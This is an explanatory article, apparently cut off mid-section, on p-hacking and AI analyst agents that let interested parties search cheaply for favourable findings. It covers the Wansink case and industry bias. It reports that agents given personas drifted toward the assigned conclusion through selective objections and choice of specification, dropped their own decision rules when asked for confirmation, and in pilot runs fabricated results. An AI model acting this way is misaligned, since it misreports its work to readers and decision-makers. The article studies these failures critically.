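# AI-assisted p-hacking and the mass production of favourable research findings

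## What p-hacking is and who gains from it

P-hacking is analysing the same data in several ways and reporting one of the analyses because it gives the wanted result, usually a statistically significant one. The practice is much older than language models, but it has become a more pressing problem because AI agents can now write and run a statistical analysis in minutes, for a dollar or two. Interested parties, meaning people or bodies that gain if a study comes out one way, can therefore search cheaply for a favourable finding. They include companies, campaign groups, parties to lawsuits and authors who need publications.

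### The p-value and the choices behind it

Suppose an all-you-can-eat pizza buffet charges some of its lunch guests $4 and others $8, at random. A researcher records what each guest paid and how many slices they ate, along with their age and sex, who they ate with, how full their plate was and whether they had dessert. The researcher wants to know whether people who pay more eat more, and finds that the $8 guests ate half a slice more on average. Price may explain the gap, or the bigger eaters may have landed in the $8 group by luck. The p-value is how often luck alone would produce a gap at least that large if price had no effect. If that would happen three times in a hundred, p = 0.03.

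By convention, researchers in psychology, biology and many other fields call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less. If no real effect exists, a single test fixed in advance will still produce a significant result, called a false positive, about 5% of the time.

A p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that price makes no difference, and a tiny p-value can accompany a trivial effect. Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists both warnings among the six principles of the American Statistical Association (ASA). *The ASA Statement on p values* (2016), by Wasserstein and Lazar, adds that using the 5% threshold as a licence to claim a discovery distorts science. A later ASA task force defended keeping p-values, provided researchers apply and interpret them properly.

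Using a p-value properly is difficult because the buffet data can be analysed in many ways. The researcher must pick an outcome (slices, or how full the plate is), an exposure (the menu price, or the price after a discount), a sample (everyone, or only those who finished their meal), a set of control variables such as age and sex, a statistical model and a test. A specification is one complete set of these choices, and the freedom to choose among specifications is called researcher degrees of freedom. Many of the choices are defensible, but they give different p-values, and a researcher who tries enough of them will get some p-values below 0.05 by chance.

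### Four practices and where fraud begins

Suppose price has no detectable effect on slices eaten. A researcher who then tests plate fill, dessert, men only and women only, and reports whichever comparison reaches p < 0.05, is p-hacking. Another researcher might notice in the same data that men eat more in the company of women, and write the paper as if theory had predicted this from the start. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr called this HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". A third practice is to leave the failed price study unpublished, so that readers see only the successes. Fabrication means inventing data, for example by adding records for guests who never came.

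Only fabrication is plainly fraud. In the other practices, every reported number can be correctly calculated from real data. Each also has an innocent counterpart, since scientists should explore their data and revise their ideas, and null results are hard to publish. The harm comes from what the reader isn't told. Still, the line between these practices and fraud is not sharp. US federal rules count "omitting data or results" as falsification where the omission misrepresents the research, and Gelman (2017) argued that inconsistent exclusions across four papers from one experiment met that description.

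Researchers can also p-hack without any sense of wrongdoing. A researcher with several reasonable measures may conclude, perhaps correctly, that the one with a significant result is the least noisy, and then wrongly draw inferences from that one alone. Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that the same problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one analysis. If *y* is the data, *T* the test statistic and *φ* the analytic choices, a researcher with a plan fixed beforehand computes *T*(*y*; *φ*), while one who fishes computes *T*(*y*; *φ*ⱼ) for many different sets of choices and reports the best. Gelman and Loken thought that most researchers instead compute *T*(*y*; *φ*(*y*)), a single test whose details they chose after seeing the data and would have chosen differently had the data been different.

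Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a maths problem depending on whether it is about health care or the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, since men might be more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, who might be more sensitive to context. The researcher sees one pattern, tests it and truthfully reports running one test. But a p-value describes how often a *procedure* would yield such a result across all the datasets chance might have produced, and under this procedure several different patterns would have counted as support for the theory.

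Gelman and Loken granted that it may seem odd to fault researchers for analyses they never ran, but replied that anyone who accepts p-values has already accepted reasoning about data that never occurred. Critics of a finished study by human researchers can rarely establish what those researchers would have done with other data, so the argument shows that a p-value is unreliable without showing that the finding is false. The damage is worst where effects and samples are small and measurements are noisy, and slight where real differences are large.

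According to the ASA's statement, readers need to know which analyses the researchers ran and how many. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agreed but called this insufficient, for the reason just given. He also disliked the word "p-hacking". In *People are missing the point on Wansink* (2018), he feared the word would smear honest scientists who make statistical errors and reassure others that their methods must be sound because they aren't cheating.

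### The Wansink case

Brian Wansink, who directed the Food and Brand Lab at Cornell University and wrote popular books on eating habits, ran an experiment at a pizza buffet in New York that charged diners $4 or $8. He hypothesised that people would eat more when the pizza cost more, but he told an interviewer "that was a null result", as quoted in Freethought Blogs' *Someone needs to start a Journal of Pizza Quality Research, stat* (2017). He gave the data to a visiting researcher. In an email that Marginal Revolution's *Mindless Researching* (2018) reproduces, he told her to look for relationships between groups of diners and the number of slices, the number of trips, how full the plates were, dessert, drinks "and so on", and to "squeeze some blood out of this rock".

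Gelman (2017) pointed out in *Statistical heartburn* that none of the four papers that followed stated the original plan. Wansink was open about the method. In late 2016 he praised the researcher's persistence in a blog post, which set off the scrutiny. Three outside researchers, Tim van der Zee, Jordan Anaya and Nick Brown, then found about 150 errors in the four papers. In the same interview, Wansink argued that he had not p-hacked because he had no registered hypothesis to massage the data towards. But the lack of a fixed hypothesis is what allowed so many results to count as findings.

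Some of the lab's work had reached public policy. One study tested whether stickers of Elmo, the Sesame Street character, would lead schoolchildren to choose an apple over a cookie. The result was p = 0.06. On Science Friday's *In A Noted Food Lab, The Glass May Be Half Empty* (2018), the reporter Stephanie Lee described an email that called this value a sticking point and suggested "tweaking" to get it below 0.05. The Smarter Lunchrooms Movement, which Wansink had co-founded, cited the published study as evidence that attractive branding raises fruit and vegetable consumption. BuzzFeed News reported in 2017 that the programme had received about $22 million in federal money and that almost 30,000 schools had adopted its techniques. The US Department of Agriculture replied that the programme was also based on other research. Wansink also contributed to the 2010 federal dietary guidelines.

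In April 2017 Cornell found errors in the pizza papers but no misconduct. In September 2018, after the JAMA medical journals had retracted six of Wansink's papers in one day, it announced findings of misconduct that included misreported data and "problematic statistical techniques". Wansink left his post. In a statement printed by Retraction Watch, he admitted mistakes and poor record-keeping but insisted there had been no fraud. Two months later WSKG's *Cornell Finds Laboratory Head Falsified Data* (2018) reported a letter in which the provost said a faculty committee had found falsification on the balance of the evidence, so the affair is not purely a case of p-hacking. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) puts the final count at 18 retractions.

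No full public account exists. Brown asked Cornell what had become of its second investigation and published the reply in *A coda to the Wansink story* (2023). Cornell said that the investigation had covered only papers linked to federal funds, that the university would not release it, and that the matter was closed.

### Who gains

The rewards Lee described for Wansink's lab, which had no drug to sell, are those of any scientific career. Posts, grants and press coverage go to people who publish often and report surprising findings. A researcher with this motive can accept almost any significant result, while a company, campaigner or litigant needs a result in a particular direction but may have far more money to spend looking for it.

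The most familiar motive is sales. In *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention*, a systematic review of whether these cholesterol-lowering drugs are worth their price, every company-sponsored study favoured the drug being studied. Manufacturers submit such analyses to the agencies that advise health systems on which treatments to pay for, so a finding can determine whether a drug gains access to a market. When a regulator is considering a limit on a chemical, its maker gains from a study that finds no harm, while a campaign against it gains from one that does. The two sides in an injury lawsuit have the same opposing interests, with damages at stake. Some companies have had writers draft articles for academics to sign.

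Medicine has the best measurements of how closely funding and results are linked, because most trial reports name their funders. In 2017 Lundh and colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, the international network that assesses medical evidence. They pooled papers published up to early 2015 that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Each risk ratio below is the share of sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with that feature, so 1 means no difference.

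| Feature | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers pooled | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |

The figure for harms is too imprecise to support a conclusion. The sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and did better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often (risk ratio 0.83). Lundh and colleagues inferred an industry bias that the standard checks don't detect.

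Newer data show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of animal experiments, is one exception, although the industry studies still drew conclusions in the drug's favour more often (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28 nonindustry studies).

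This evidence does not show that any particular sponsored study is biased. A ratio of 1.27 means that if a set of independent studies yields 100 favourable results, the same number of sponsored studies yields about 127. Even if bias caused all 27 extra results, the other 100 would have been favourable anyway, and the ratio can't be used to tell which are which. Biased analysis may not explain the whole excess. Companies may mostly fund large trials of products that already looked promising. They may also test a drug against a weak rival, and such a trial can be accurate about that comparison but give a doctor little help in choosing the best treatment.

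### What an AI analyst does

An AI analyst is a language-model agent that writes and runs analysis code and reports a conclusion. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a typical set-up, in which the agent receives a dataset, a hypothesis in ordinary language and the quantity to estimate. It has a Python session, a command line and a file editor, and a limit of 250 messages or 60 minutes. Working without human intervention, the agent cleans the data, decides how to handle missing values, picks the control variables and the statistical model, runs the code, inspects the output and revises. It then submits a script and a written report, with an estimate, a p-value and a verdict on whether the data support the hypothesis. In pilot runs some agents submitted confident reports of results they had made up, so Bertran and colleagues had a second model check every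 transcript.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had their agents search more systematically. In each of a session's ten rounds, the agent fitted ten candidate models, logged the code, the results and its reasons, and used all the earlier results to choose what to try next. After the tenth round, it selected one of the 100 specifications as its final report. The other 99 appear only in the logs, so someone who reads only the final report doesn't see them. A session took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

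## How repeated analysis produces a wanted result, and what low cost changes

A researcher who can run 100 specifications is much more likely to get a wanted result than one who can run only three, and a short formula gives the difference in probability.

### The chance of at least one false positive

Suppose the price of the pizza buffet has no effect on anything. A researcher runs *k* independent tests, each with a false-positive rate of *a*. One test fails to reach significance with probability 1 − *a*. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so all *k* tests fail with probability (1 − *a*)ᵏ, and the chance of at least one false positive is

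1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ

At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, when no real effect exists, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% for five independent tests, 40% for ten and 64% for 20. It passes 50% at 14 tests.

That calculation applies to a researcher who will accept any significant result. A restaurant chain defending a price rise needs to find that people who pay more enjoy the food more. Standard tests count a large difference in either direction as significant, so only half of the false positives, or 2.5% of all tests, favour the chain. With *a* = 0.025, the chain needs 28 tests for an even chance of at least one such result, since 1 − 0.975²⁸ is about 0.51. A hundred tests give a 92% chance.

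### Why specifications on the same data give fewer

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but specifications run on one dataset share most of their data. If the $8 guests happened not to eat more than the $4 guests, they probably still won't after the researcher drops the three people who left early. A non-significant result on one specification makes another on the next more likely, so the chance of at least one false positive is lower than the formula gives. If the tests are perfectly correlated, the rate stays at 5% however many are run.

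Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured the effect of four liberties psychologists commonly took. They generated 15,000 samples of random numbers with no real effect, starting from 20 observations per group, and counted how often at least one analysis was statistically significant.

| Liberty | False positives at p < 0.05 | False positives at p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
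| Testing two correlated outcomes and their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Adding 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Controlling for gender, or testing whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Running three conditions and reporting any two, or all three | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| All four together | 60.7% | 21.5% |

The first row shows that correlation between tests lowers the false-positive rate. Three independent tests would produce a false positive 14.3% of the time, but these three did so 9.5% of the time, about as often as two independent tests would. All four liberties together produced a false positive about as often as 18 independent tests would.

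The three psychologists also demonstrated this with a real experiment on 20 undergraduates. They truthfully reported that students who had listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than students who had heard a different song (p = 0.04).

Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, simulated 12 p-hacking strategies. Choosing among ten uncorrelated outcomes produced false positives about 40% of the time, as the formula predicts, and correlated outcomes produced fewer. Larger samples did not protect against this strategy. Combining strategies brought diminishing returns. Choosing among rules for removing outliers added ten percentage points to the false-positive rate when used alone, but only 3.5 points when the simulated researcher had already tried other ways of filling in missing data, transforming variables and redefining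 a scale.

The formula therefore overstates the risk more when the specifications are similar. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) distinguishes fast p-hacking, where the p-value changes a lot from one analysis to the next, from slow p-hacking, where it moves a little each time. Switching to an unrelated outcome is usually fast, while adding one more control variable is usually slow. The formula fits only the fast kind. Dependence can also make the formula understate the risk, as *The Certainty Bound* (2026) points out. If tests tend to succeed where others fail, the chance of a false positive can be above the formula's figure, though never above *k* times *a*.

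### What a search costs

Miao and colleagues ran 15-minute sessions for $1.68 each, or roughly $0.016 per specification. They used agents given different prior beliefs to run more than 6,000 specifications on one research question for about $100. At that rate, 28 analyses would cost about 45 cents.

An analyst's time costs far more than an agent's. According to *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026), AI cuts the time for a new specification from hours to seconds. For illustration, an analyst who costs $50 an hour and needs an hour per specification would cost $5,000 for a hundred specifications, about 3,000 times the price of the agent's session. If the analyst adapts an existing script and needs only five minutes per specification, the cost falls to about $420, or about 250 times the price of the session. Neither comparison includes the time someone spends preparing the agent's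 data and checking its work.

Computing time was already cheap before language models. *Regression Costs Fall, Mining Ratios Rise, Publication Bias Looms*, an essay on macroeconomics, estimated that the cost of running a regression was falling by perhaps 10–15% a year. Informal polls suggested that economists ran well over 25 regressions for each one they published. If the regressions had been independent tests of nonexistent effects, running 25 would have given a 72% chance of at least one false positive.

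Agents reduce the human effort needed for the skilled work around a regression. Miao and colleagues list the time, coding skill, statistical expertise and interpretation that a person needs to search through alternative analyses, and note that an agent also supplies a coherent rationale for each one. *Vibe Econometrics* shows how reasonable such a search can look. An analyst with an AI assistant estimates whether a rule requiring prior authorisation has reduced medical imaging. Leaving out emergency scans, which the rule doesn't cover, gives a 7% reduction with p = 0.03. Restricting the sample to continuously enrolled members gives 9% with p = 0.01. Each step has a good justification, but the analyst has tried four specifications and kept the most favourable. Unless the analyst deliberately keeps a record, nothing shows that they ran the other three.

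Earlier estimates of p-hacking also assumed that researchers would not automate it. Stefan and Schönbrodt stated this assumption and gave it as their reason for not simulating every combination of control variables. With ten possible controls, their procedure runs 20 tests, but there are 1,024 combinations. An agent could test them all for about $16. Many of these tests would be nearly identical, so the false-positive rate would rise much less than the number of tests.

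Low cost matters most when a study allows many defensible choices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about studies in which AI agents are the experimental subjects. Another run costs pennies, and researchers can vary the model, prompt wording, settings and scoring method. A simulation of a single psychological effect in language models covered 2,430 specifications.

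Search that takes little effort can also find true results. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) let agents search for better ways to combine economic forecasts, logged what they tried, and then tested the results on data held back from the search. The agents found methods that beat the original study's benchmarks, and the held-back data helped separate robust improvements from methods that only suited one sample.

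### A significance threshold that allows for the search

The Bonferroni correction, the standard correction for multiple tests, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. A researcher who runs ten tests must reach p < 0.005 instead of p < 0.05. This works if readers know how many tests were run, and if the researcher doesn't respond to the stricter threshold by running more. In *Researcher Incentives and Empirical Methods*, Glaeser (2006) argued that economists, who assume opportunism almost everywhere else, should expect researchers to mine data and should design methods that anticipate it.

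McCloskey and Michaillat (2020), in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, model a researcher who tests an effect that doesn't exist. Each analysis reaches significance with probability *s*, the significance threshold in force. After an insignificant result, the researcher can complete another analysis with probability *g*. Otherwise the project ends, perhaps because the funding has run out or a rival has published first. Significant results earn more than insignificant ones, so the researcher always continues if possible.

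The first analysis succeeds with probability *s*. The researcher succeeds at the second attempt with probability *g*(1 − *s*)*s*, at the third with probability *g*²(1 − *s*)²*s*, and so on. Adding these up gives the overall false-positive rate:

*s* / (1 − *g*(1 − *s*))

With *s* = 0.05 and *g* = 0.8, the rate is 21%. To bring it back down to a target *a*, set the expression equal to *a* and solve for *s*:

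*s* = *a*(1 − *g*) / (1 − *ag*)

| Chance *g* of completing another analysis | False positives at a threshold of 0.05 | Average number of analyses at that threshold | Threshold that restores a 5% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 21% | 4.2 | 0.0104 |
| 0.9 | 34% | 6.9 | 0.0052 |
| 0.99 | 84% | 16.8 | 0.0005 |

The last column already accounts for researchers searching longer under a stricter threshold. At *g* = 0.8, the average search lengthens from 4.2 analyses to 4.8, and at *g* = 0.99, from about 17 to 95. Because specifications on one dataset are usually positively correlated, these thresholds are somewhat stricter than necessary, and the actual false-positive rate stays below 5%.

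McCloskey and Michaillat estimated *g* from the share of studies that end without a result. Earlier reviews had traced 4,563 medical studies. About 14% never started, and of those that started and had since ended, about 11% had stopped early, which puts *g* between 0.77 and 0.86. Social-science studies gave a range of 0.73 to 0.91. McCloskey and Michaillat settled on 0.8, which means dividing the usual threshold by five. The version published in July 2026, *Critical Values Robust to P-Hacking*, has the same rule for medical science.

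Those estimates describe people who collect new data for every attempt. An agent re-analysing a file it already has faces few of the obstacles that end a human project, so *g* may be much closer to 1. The value of 0.99 is illustrative. McCloskey and Michaillat concluded that thresholds should be stricter for better-funded teams and should tighten whenever technology, such as online surveys, makes p-hacking easier. As *g* approaches 1, the researcher becomes certain to succeed eventually, and the required threshold shrinks towards zero.

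Strict significance thresholds make real effects harder to detect, especially for honest researchers, who run one planned analysis while those who search for a result get many more attempts. If a study is large enough to detect a real effect 80% of the time at the 0.05 threshold, a single planned analysis will detect the same effect only about a quarter of the time at 0.0005.

### How many positive findings are true

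The false-positive rate is not the chance that a given finding is false. That also depends on how many of the hypotheses that researchers test are true. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, wrote *R* for the ratio of true to false hypotheses in a field and 1 − *β* for a study's power, its chance of detecting an effect that exists. The share of significant findings that are true is then

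(1 − *β*)*R* / ((1 − *β*)*R* + *a*)

If researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true (*R* = 0.25), with 80% power, they detect 160 of the true effects. At a false-positive rate of 5%, they also report 40 of the 800 false ones, so 80% of their findings are true. If searching raises the false-positive rate to 50%, they report 400 false effects, and only 29% of their findings (160 of 560) are true. Searching also turns up real effects that a single test would have missed, but even if researchers found all 200, only a third of their findings would be true.

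Combining this formula with McCloskey and Michaillat's model gives 53% for *g* = 0.8 and 23% for *g* = 0.99. As *g* approaches 1, the figure falls towards 20%, the share of hypotheses that were true before testing. *The Certainty Bound* proves this result for researchers who search without limit and never publish a null result, which means that a significant finding from such a search does not make its hypothesis any more likely to be true.

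Ioannidis modelled manipulation as *u*, the share of analyses that should not have produced a finding but that researchers report as findings anyway. He expected *u* to be larger in fields with more flexible methods and stronger financial interests. Using plausible inputs, he calculated that a finding from a well-run randomised trial would be true about 85% of the time if the treatment had an even chance of working. For exploratory epidemiology with ten false hypotheses for every true one, the figure was about 20%, even with good statistical power.

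Goodman and Greenland (2007) accepted that more published claims are false than many people suspect, but called the argument for the title partly circular. They argued that the model discounts the evidence from every study so heavily that even a meta-analysis can provide only modest evidence against the null hypothesis. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the probability of a finding being true ranged from 0.1% to 85% in his examples, and that the equations work for any p-value. The dispute is mainly about how large *u* is. The equations can be used to calculate how a given amount of selection would affect a literature, but that amount has to be measured separately.

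In *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, Head, Holman and colleagues (2015) used text-mining to collect p-values from papers across the sciences. They found signs of p-hacking throughout, but its effect seemed weak compared with the real effects under study, and they judged that it probably did not drastically alter the conclusions of meta-analyses. But their evidence predates AI analysts and comes from a literature in which each additional analysis took a person's time.

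### What a search cannot reach

Randomised trials usually leave analysts fewer choices. Random assignment makes control variables less important, and a protocol normally names the main outcome. An outcome such as death is also hard to redefine. This protection is incomplete because trials often measure many secondary outcomes. Stefan and Schönbrodt cite a review of Danish trials which found that half of the efficacy outcomes in each trial were incompletely reported.

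The data also limit what repeated analysis can produce, whatever the budget. If specifications were independent, about 2,800 tests, costing $44, would give an even chance of a result with the wanted sign and a p-value below 0.0005. But few datasets allow anything like that many independent tests of one question. In *Ambitious P-Hacking and P-Curve 4.0*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2016) simulated researchers who had already pushed a nonexistent effect below 0.05 and wanted to reach 0.01. This took nine times as many analyses, and often failed because the researchers had only 96 alternatives to try.

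Miao and colleagues measured the range of results that different analyses could produce for one real question, whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. They expressed each result as a *z*-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, which is significant above about 2 or below about −2. After they removed analyses with major errors, the middle 95% of results ran from −5.3 to 2.9. Someone who wanted a significant result could therefore have found one in either direction, but very strong positive results were rare, and 71% of the estimates were negative.

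On the scale of effect sizes, that range was 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's 95% confidence interval. A confidence interval reflects chance in who was sampled, but most of the spread here came from the choice of analysis. This points to a weakness in the arithmetic above, which treats false findings as the result of sampling error. In large observational datasets, sampling error is small but systematic errors remain.

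Suppose coffee has no effect on health, but coffee drinkers smoke slightly more, which makes them look less healthy by 0.02 standard deviations. In a comparison of 100 drinkers with 100 others, this difference is too small to distinguish from chance. With 100,000 people in each group, the expected *z* is about 4.5, and p is below 0.00001. Another specification might leave in an equal bias in the opposite direction, for instance because people who are already ill give up coffee. An interested party can then choose the sign of the result by choosing which bias to leave in, and either result would be expected to pass a threshold of 0.0005. More data would not remove the bias. Ioannidis showed that even without either kind of chance error, the share of findings that are true could not exceed 1 − *u*/(*R* + *u*). With *R* = 0.25 and *u* = 0.1, that maximum is 71%.

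He also described a hypothetical field in which no nutrient affects a certain tumour, yet the literature links 60 nutrients to it, with relative risks between 1.2 and 1.4. Those relative risks would measure only the bias in the research.

### Readers who expect selection

A reader who knows that an interested party has searched through analyses for a favourable result can discount its findings. A significant result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by the power divided by the false-positive rate. For one planned test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, this factor is 0.8/0.05, or 16. If a search has raised power to 1 and the false-positive rate to 0.5, the factor is 2. If searching is free and unlimited, both rates reach 1, so the factor is 1 and the reader should ignore the result. Readers then have no reason to trust a company that ran a single analysis more than one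 that ran thousands, unless the first company can prove it ran only one.

Economists have studied this situation as a game between a sender, who gathers evidence privately and can hide some of it, and a receiver, who knows this and must make a decision. Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), in *Strategic Private Experimentation*, found that the sender can still persuade the receiver by showing enough favourable results, if each is sufficiently precise. If the sender can show only a few results, persuasion becomes impossible when the sender's stakes are too high, probably because a sender with much to gain would keep experimenting until it had enough favourable results to show.

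*Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017) shows that secrecy can leave the receiver better informed. In its model, the sender designs each experiment and chooses which outcomes to reveal. Private experiments persuade less often than public ones because a sceptical receiver forces the sender to produce stronger evidence, and decisions improve as the sender's stakes rise. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) adds uncertainty about how many extra experiments the sender can run. If the receiver is uncertain enough and the sender would be tempted to disclose selectively, the sender does worse than one who could credibly promise to run no extra experiments.

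These results depend on receivers understanding the sender's incentives and reasoning correctly about what they haven't seen. They also concern new experiments, which add evidence, whereas an AI analyst working on one dataset mostly reanalyses existing evidence. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes a laboratory test of a related game, in which some participants played researchers who could manipulate the choice of sample and others played evaluators who decided whether to approve the result. The researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators' behaviour differed significantly from its predictions, and the researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the choice of sample.

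## Steering an AI analyst towards a conclusion

An interested party that has run 100 specifications can have an AI analyst choose which one to report, and can influence that choice. Steering means shifting an AI analyst's conclusion through the instructions or beliefs it receives, while the data and the question stay the same. A coffee company could tell its agent that coffee is good for people, or go further and ask for evidence of a benefit. Experiments published in 2026 tested both approaches. They found that asking for confirmation can change an agent's conclusions, but their results conflict on whether supplying a belief is enough.

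### Giving an agent a belief

Miao and colleagues asked their agents whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. Human researchers have published conflicting answers to all four questions. For each question, the team wrote two opposing personas, which are short descriptions of a scientist and their beliefs. For immigration, one persona was a scientist who wanted tougher laws and thought that immigration undermines support for welfare, and the other was a scientist who wanted looser laws and thought that it does not. Every persona included a request for a rigorous analysis, but not for a particular result.

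Twenty agents worked under each persona, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each agent fitted its 100 specifications and chose one to report, which gave 160 reports. Miao and colleagues based their results on the 137 reports in which a separate AI reviewer found no major error.

Forty-two research teams with known stances on immigration had already analysed the same international survey, providing a human benchmark for the immigration question. Each team estimated how much support for welfare programmes changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of the pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams differed by 2.8 percentage points. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points in the same direction, or 72% of the human gap according to Miao and colleagues. Opposing personas also produced different results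 on coffee, social media and gut bacteria. A similar immigration gap appeared when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, replaced Claude Code.

The two groups of agents differed even more in statistical significance. Their average *z*-statistics were 5.7 apart, compared with 0.6 for the human teams. For someone who needs a p-value below 0.05, this difference matters more than the difference in estimates.

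To test whether the two groups had found different parts of a complicated truth, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, which broke any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two groups' estimates were still 0.8 points apart, so this gap came from the agents' analytic choices.

According to the logs, agents with opposing personas got almost identical results on all four questions in the first round, but the gap between them then widened from round to round. The two sides differed, for example, in how they measured immigration. Specifications that used the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad) mostly gave negative effects on support for welfare, while those that used the flow of new migrants tended to give positive effects. The pro-immigration agents used flows more often, and stocks less often, than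 the anti-immigration agents did.

Two agents ran nearly the same regression, pooling all the countries, and both found small negative effects. The anti-immigration agent recorded that immigration was consistently associated with less support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and planned to compare each country with itself over time instead. The objection is reasonable, since countries differ in many ways besides immigration, but an agent that raises such objections only to unwelcome results will end up with a biased set of analyses. Across all the agents' specifications, comparing each country with itself over time made a positive result slightly less likely, so an agent may need several attempts to get the result that suits its persona.

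Agents added to the bias when they chose which specification to report. On all four questions, the specification they reported was closer to their persona's belief than the average specification from their tenth round. Exploration and selection both accounted for a substantial part of the final gap.

Two other experiments found that giving an AI analyst a belief about the hypothesis has little effect on its own. Bertran and colleagues used three datasets and fixed in advance the quantity that agents had to estimate. The agents tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, using a dataset on referees' decisions; whether AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, using a randomised trial; and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology, using a series of American election surveys. Some agents received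 a persona that described the hypothesis as plausible, and others received one that described it as implausible. The two groups differed only modestly in how often they declared the hypothesis supported, and their p-values looked much like those of agents with a neutral prompt.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) returned to the immigration survey with newer models: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent completed 20 runs with a neutral prompt and 20 as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. For both agents, the average standardised effect was −0.008 with the neutral prompt and −0.007 with the belief. The number of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, but chance could easily produce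 either change. The belief changed the agents' methods but did not move their estimates towards it. Claude Code, for instance, analysed more countries, and Codex built more elaborate models.

Even the human benchmark is less settled than it appears from the 72% figure. Bertran and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one on the immigration question, in which human analysts' prior beliefs were only weakly associated with their results. The 2.8-point gap comes from a later reanalysis of the immigration teams' work.

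### Asking an agent for confirmation

Bertran and colleagues also wrote two personas to steer agents towards supporting the hypothesis. The milder one directed agents to look for supportive specifications within conventional practice, and the stronger one openly encouraged p-hacking. Agents with the stronger persona declared the hypothesis supported more often than agents with the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for the television question and 66 points for the programming trial. All four language models in the experiment, two from Anthropic and two from the Chinese company Alibaba, shifted in the same direction. The p-values also fell on the football and programming questions, but much less on the television question.

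Alizadeh and colleagues found that a similar request changed one agent's conclusions but hardly changed its calculations. The prompt asked agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies. Claude Code then declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from two, but the share of its models with a significant negative effect rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Codex's supportive verdicts increased slightly, from three to five.

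Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal to missing decision rules. With the neutral prompt, Claude Code often wrote down beforehand what would count as support, such as significant negative effects on at least four of six survey questions. When the prompt asked for confirmation, the number of plans with an explicit rule fell from 11 to 8, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule ended in a verdict of support.

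Missing rules cannot be the whole explanation, however. If ten to 12 of the 18 supportive verdicts came from runs without a rule, the other six to eight came from the eight runs with one. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule reached a supportive verdict. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with ten under the neutral prompt. A written rule apparently gave little protection because the agent often did not apply it when writing the conclusion.

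*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) tested interpretation separately from analysis by giving a language model finished results to describe. The results were invented and came in four kinds: a clear effect, an apparent effect that disappeared after a check for confounding, a null result from a study large enough to be informative, and a null result from a study too small to support a conclusion. The instructions asked for a neutral description, an honest one, a harshly critical one, or a search for anything that might be significant. Each combination produced 30 responses, for a total of 480. In a separate step, a language model compared every response with the correct interpretation.

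Asking for a search for significance rarely led to false claims of an effect. For the large null study, all 30 responses kept the correct conclusion, although the judge found a slanted tone in 27 of them. For the small study, all 30 were wrong, but mostly because they presented the result as a credible null when the study could not rule out a real effect.

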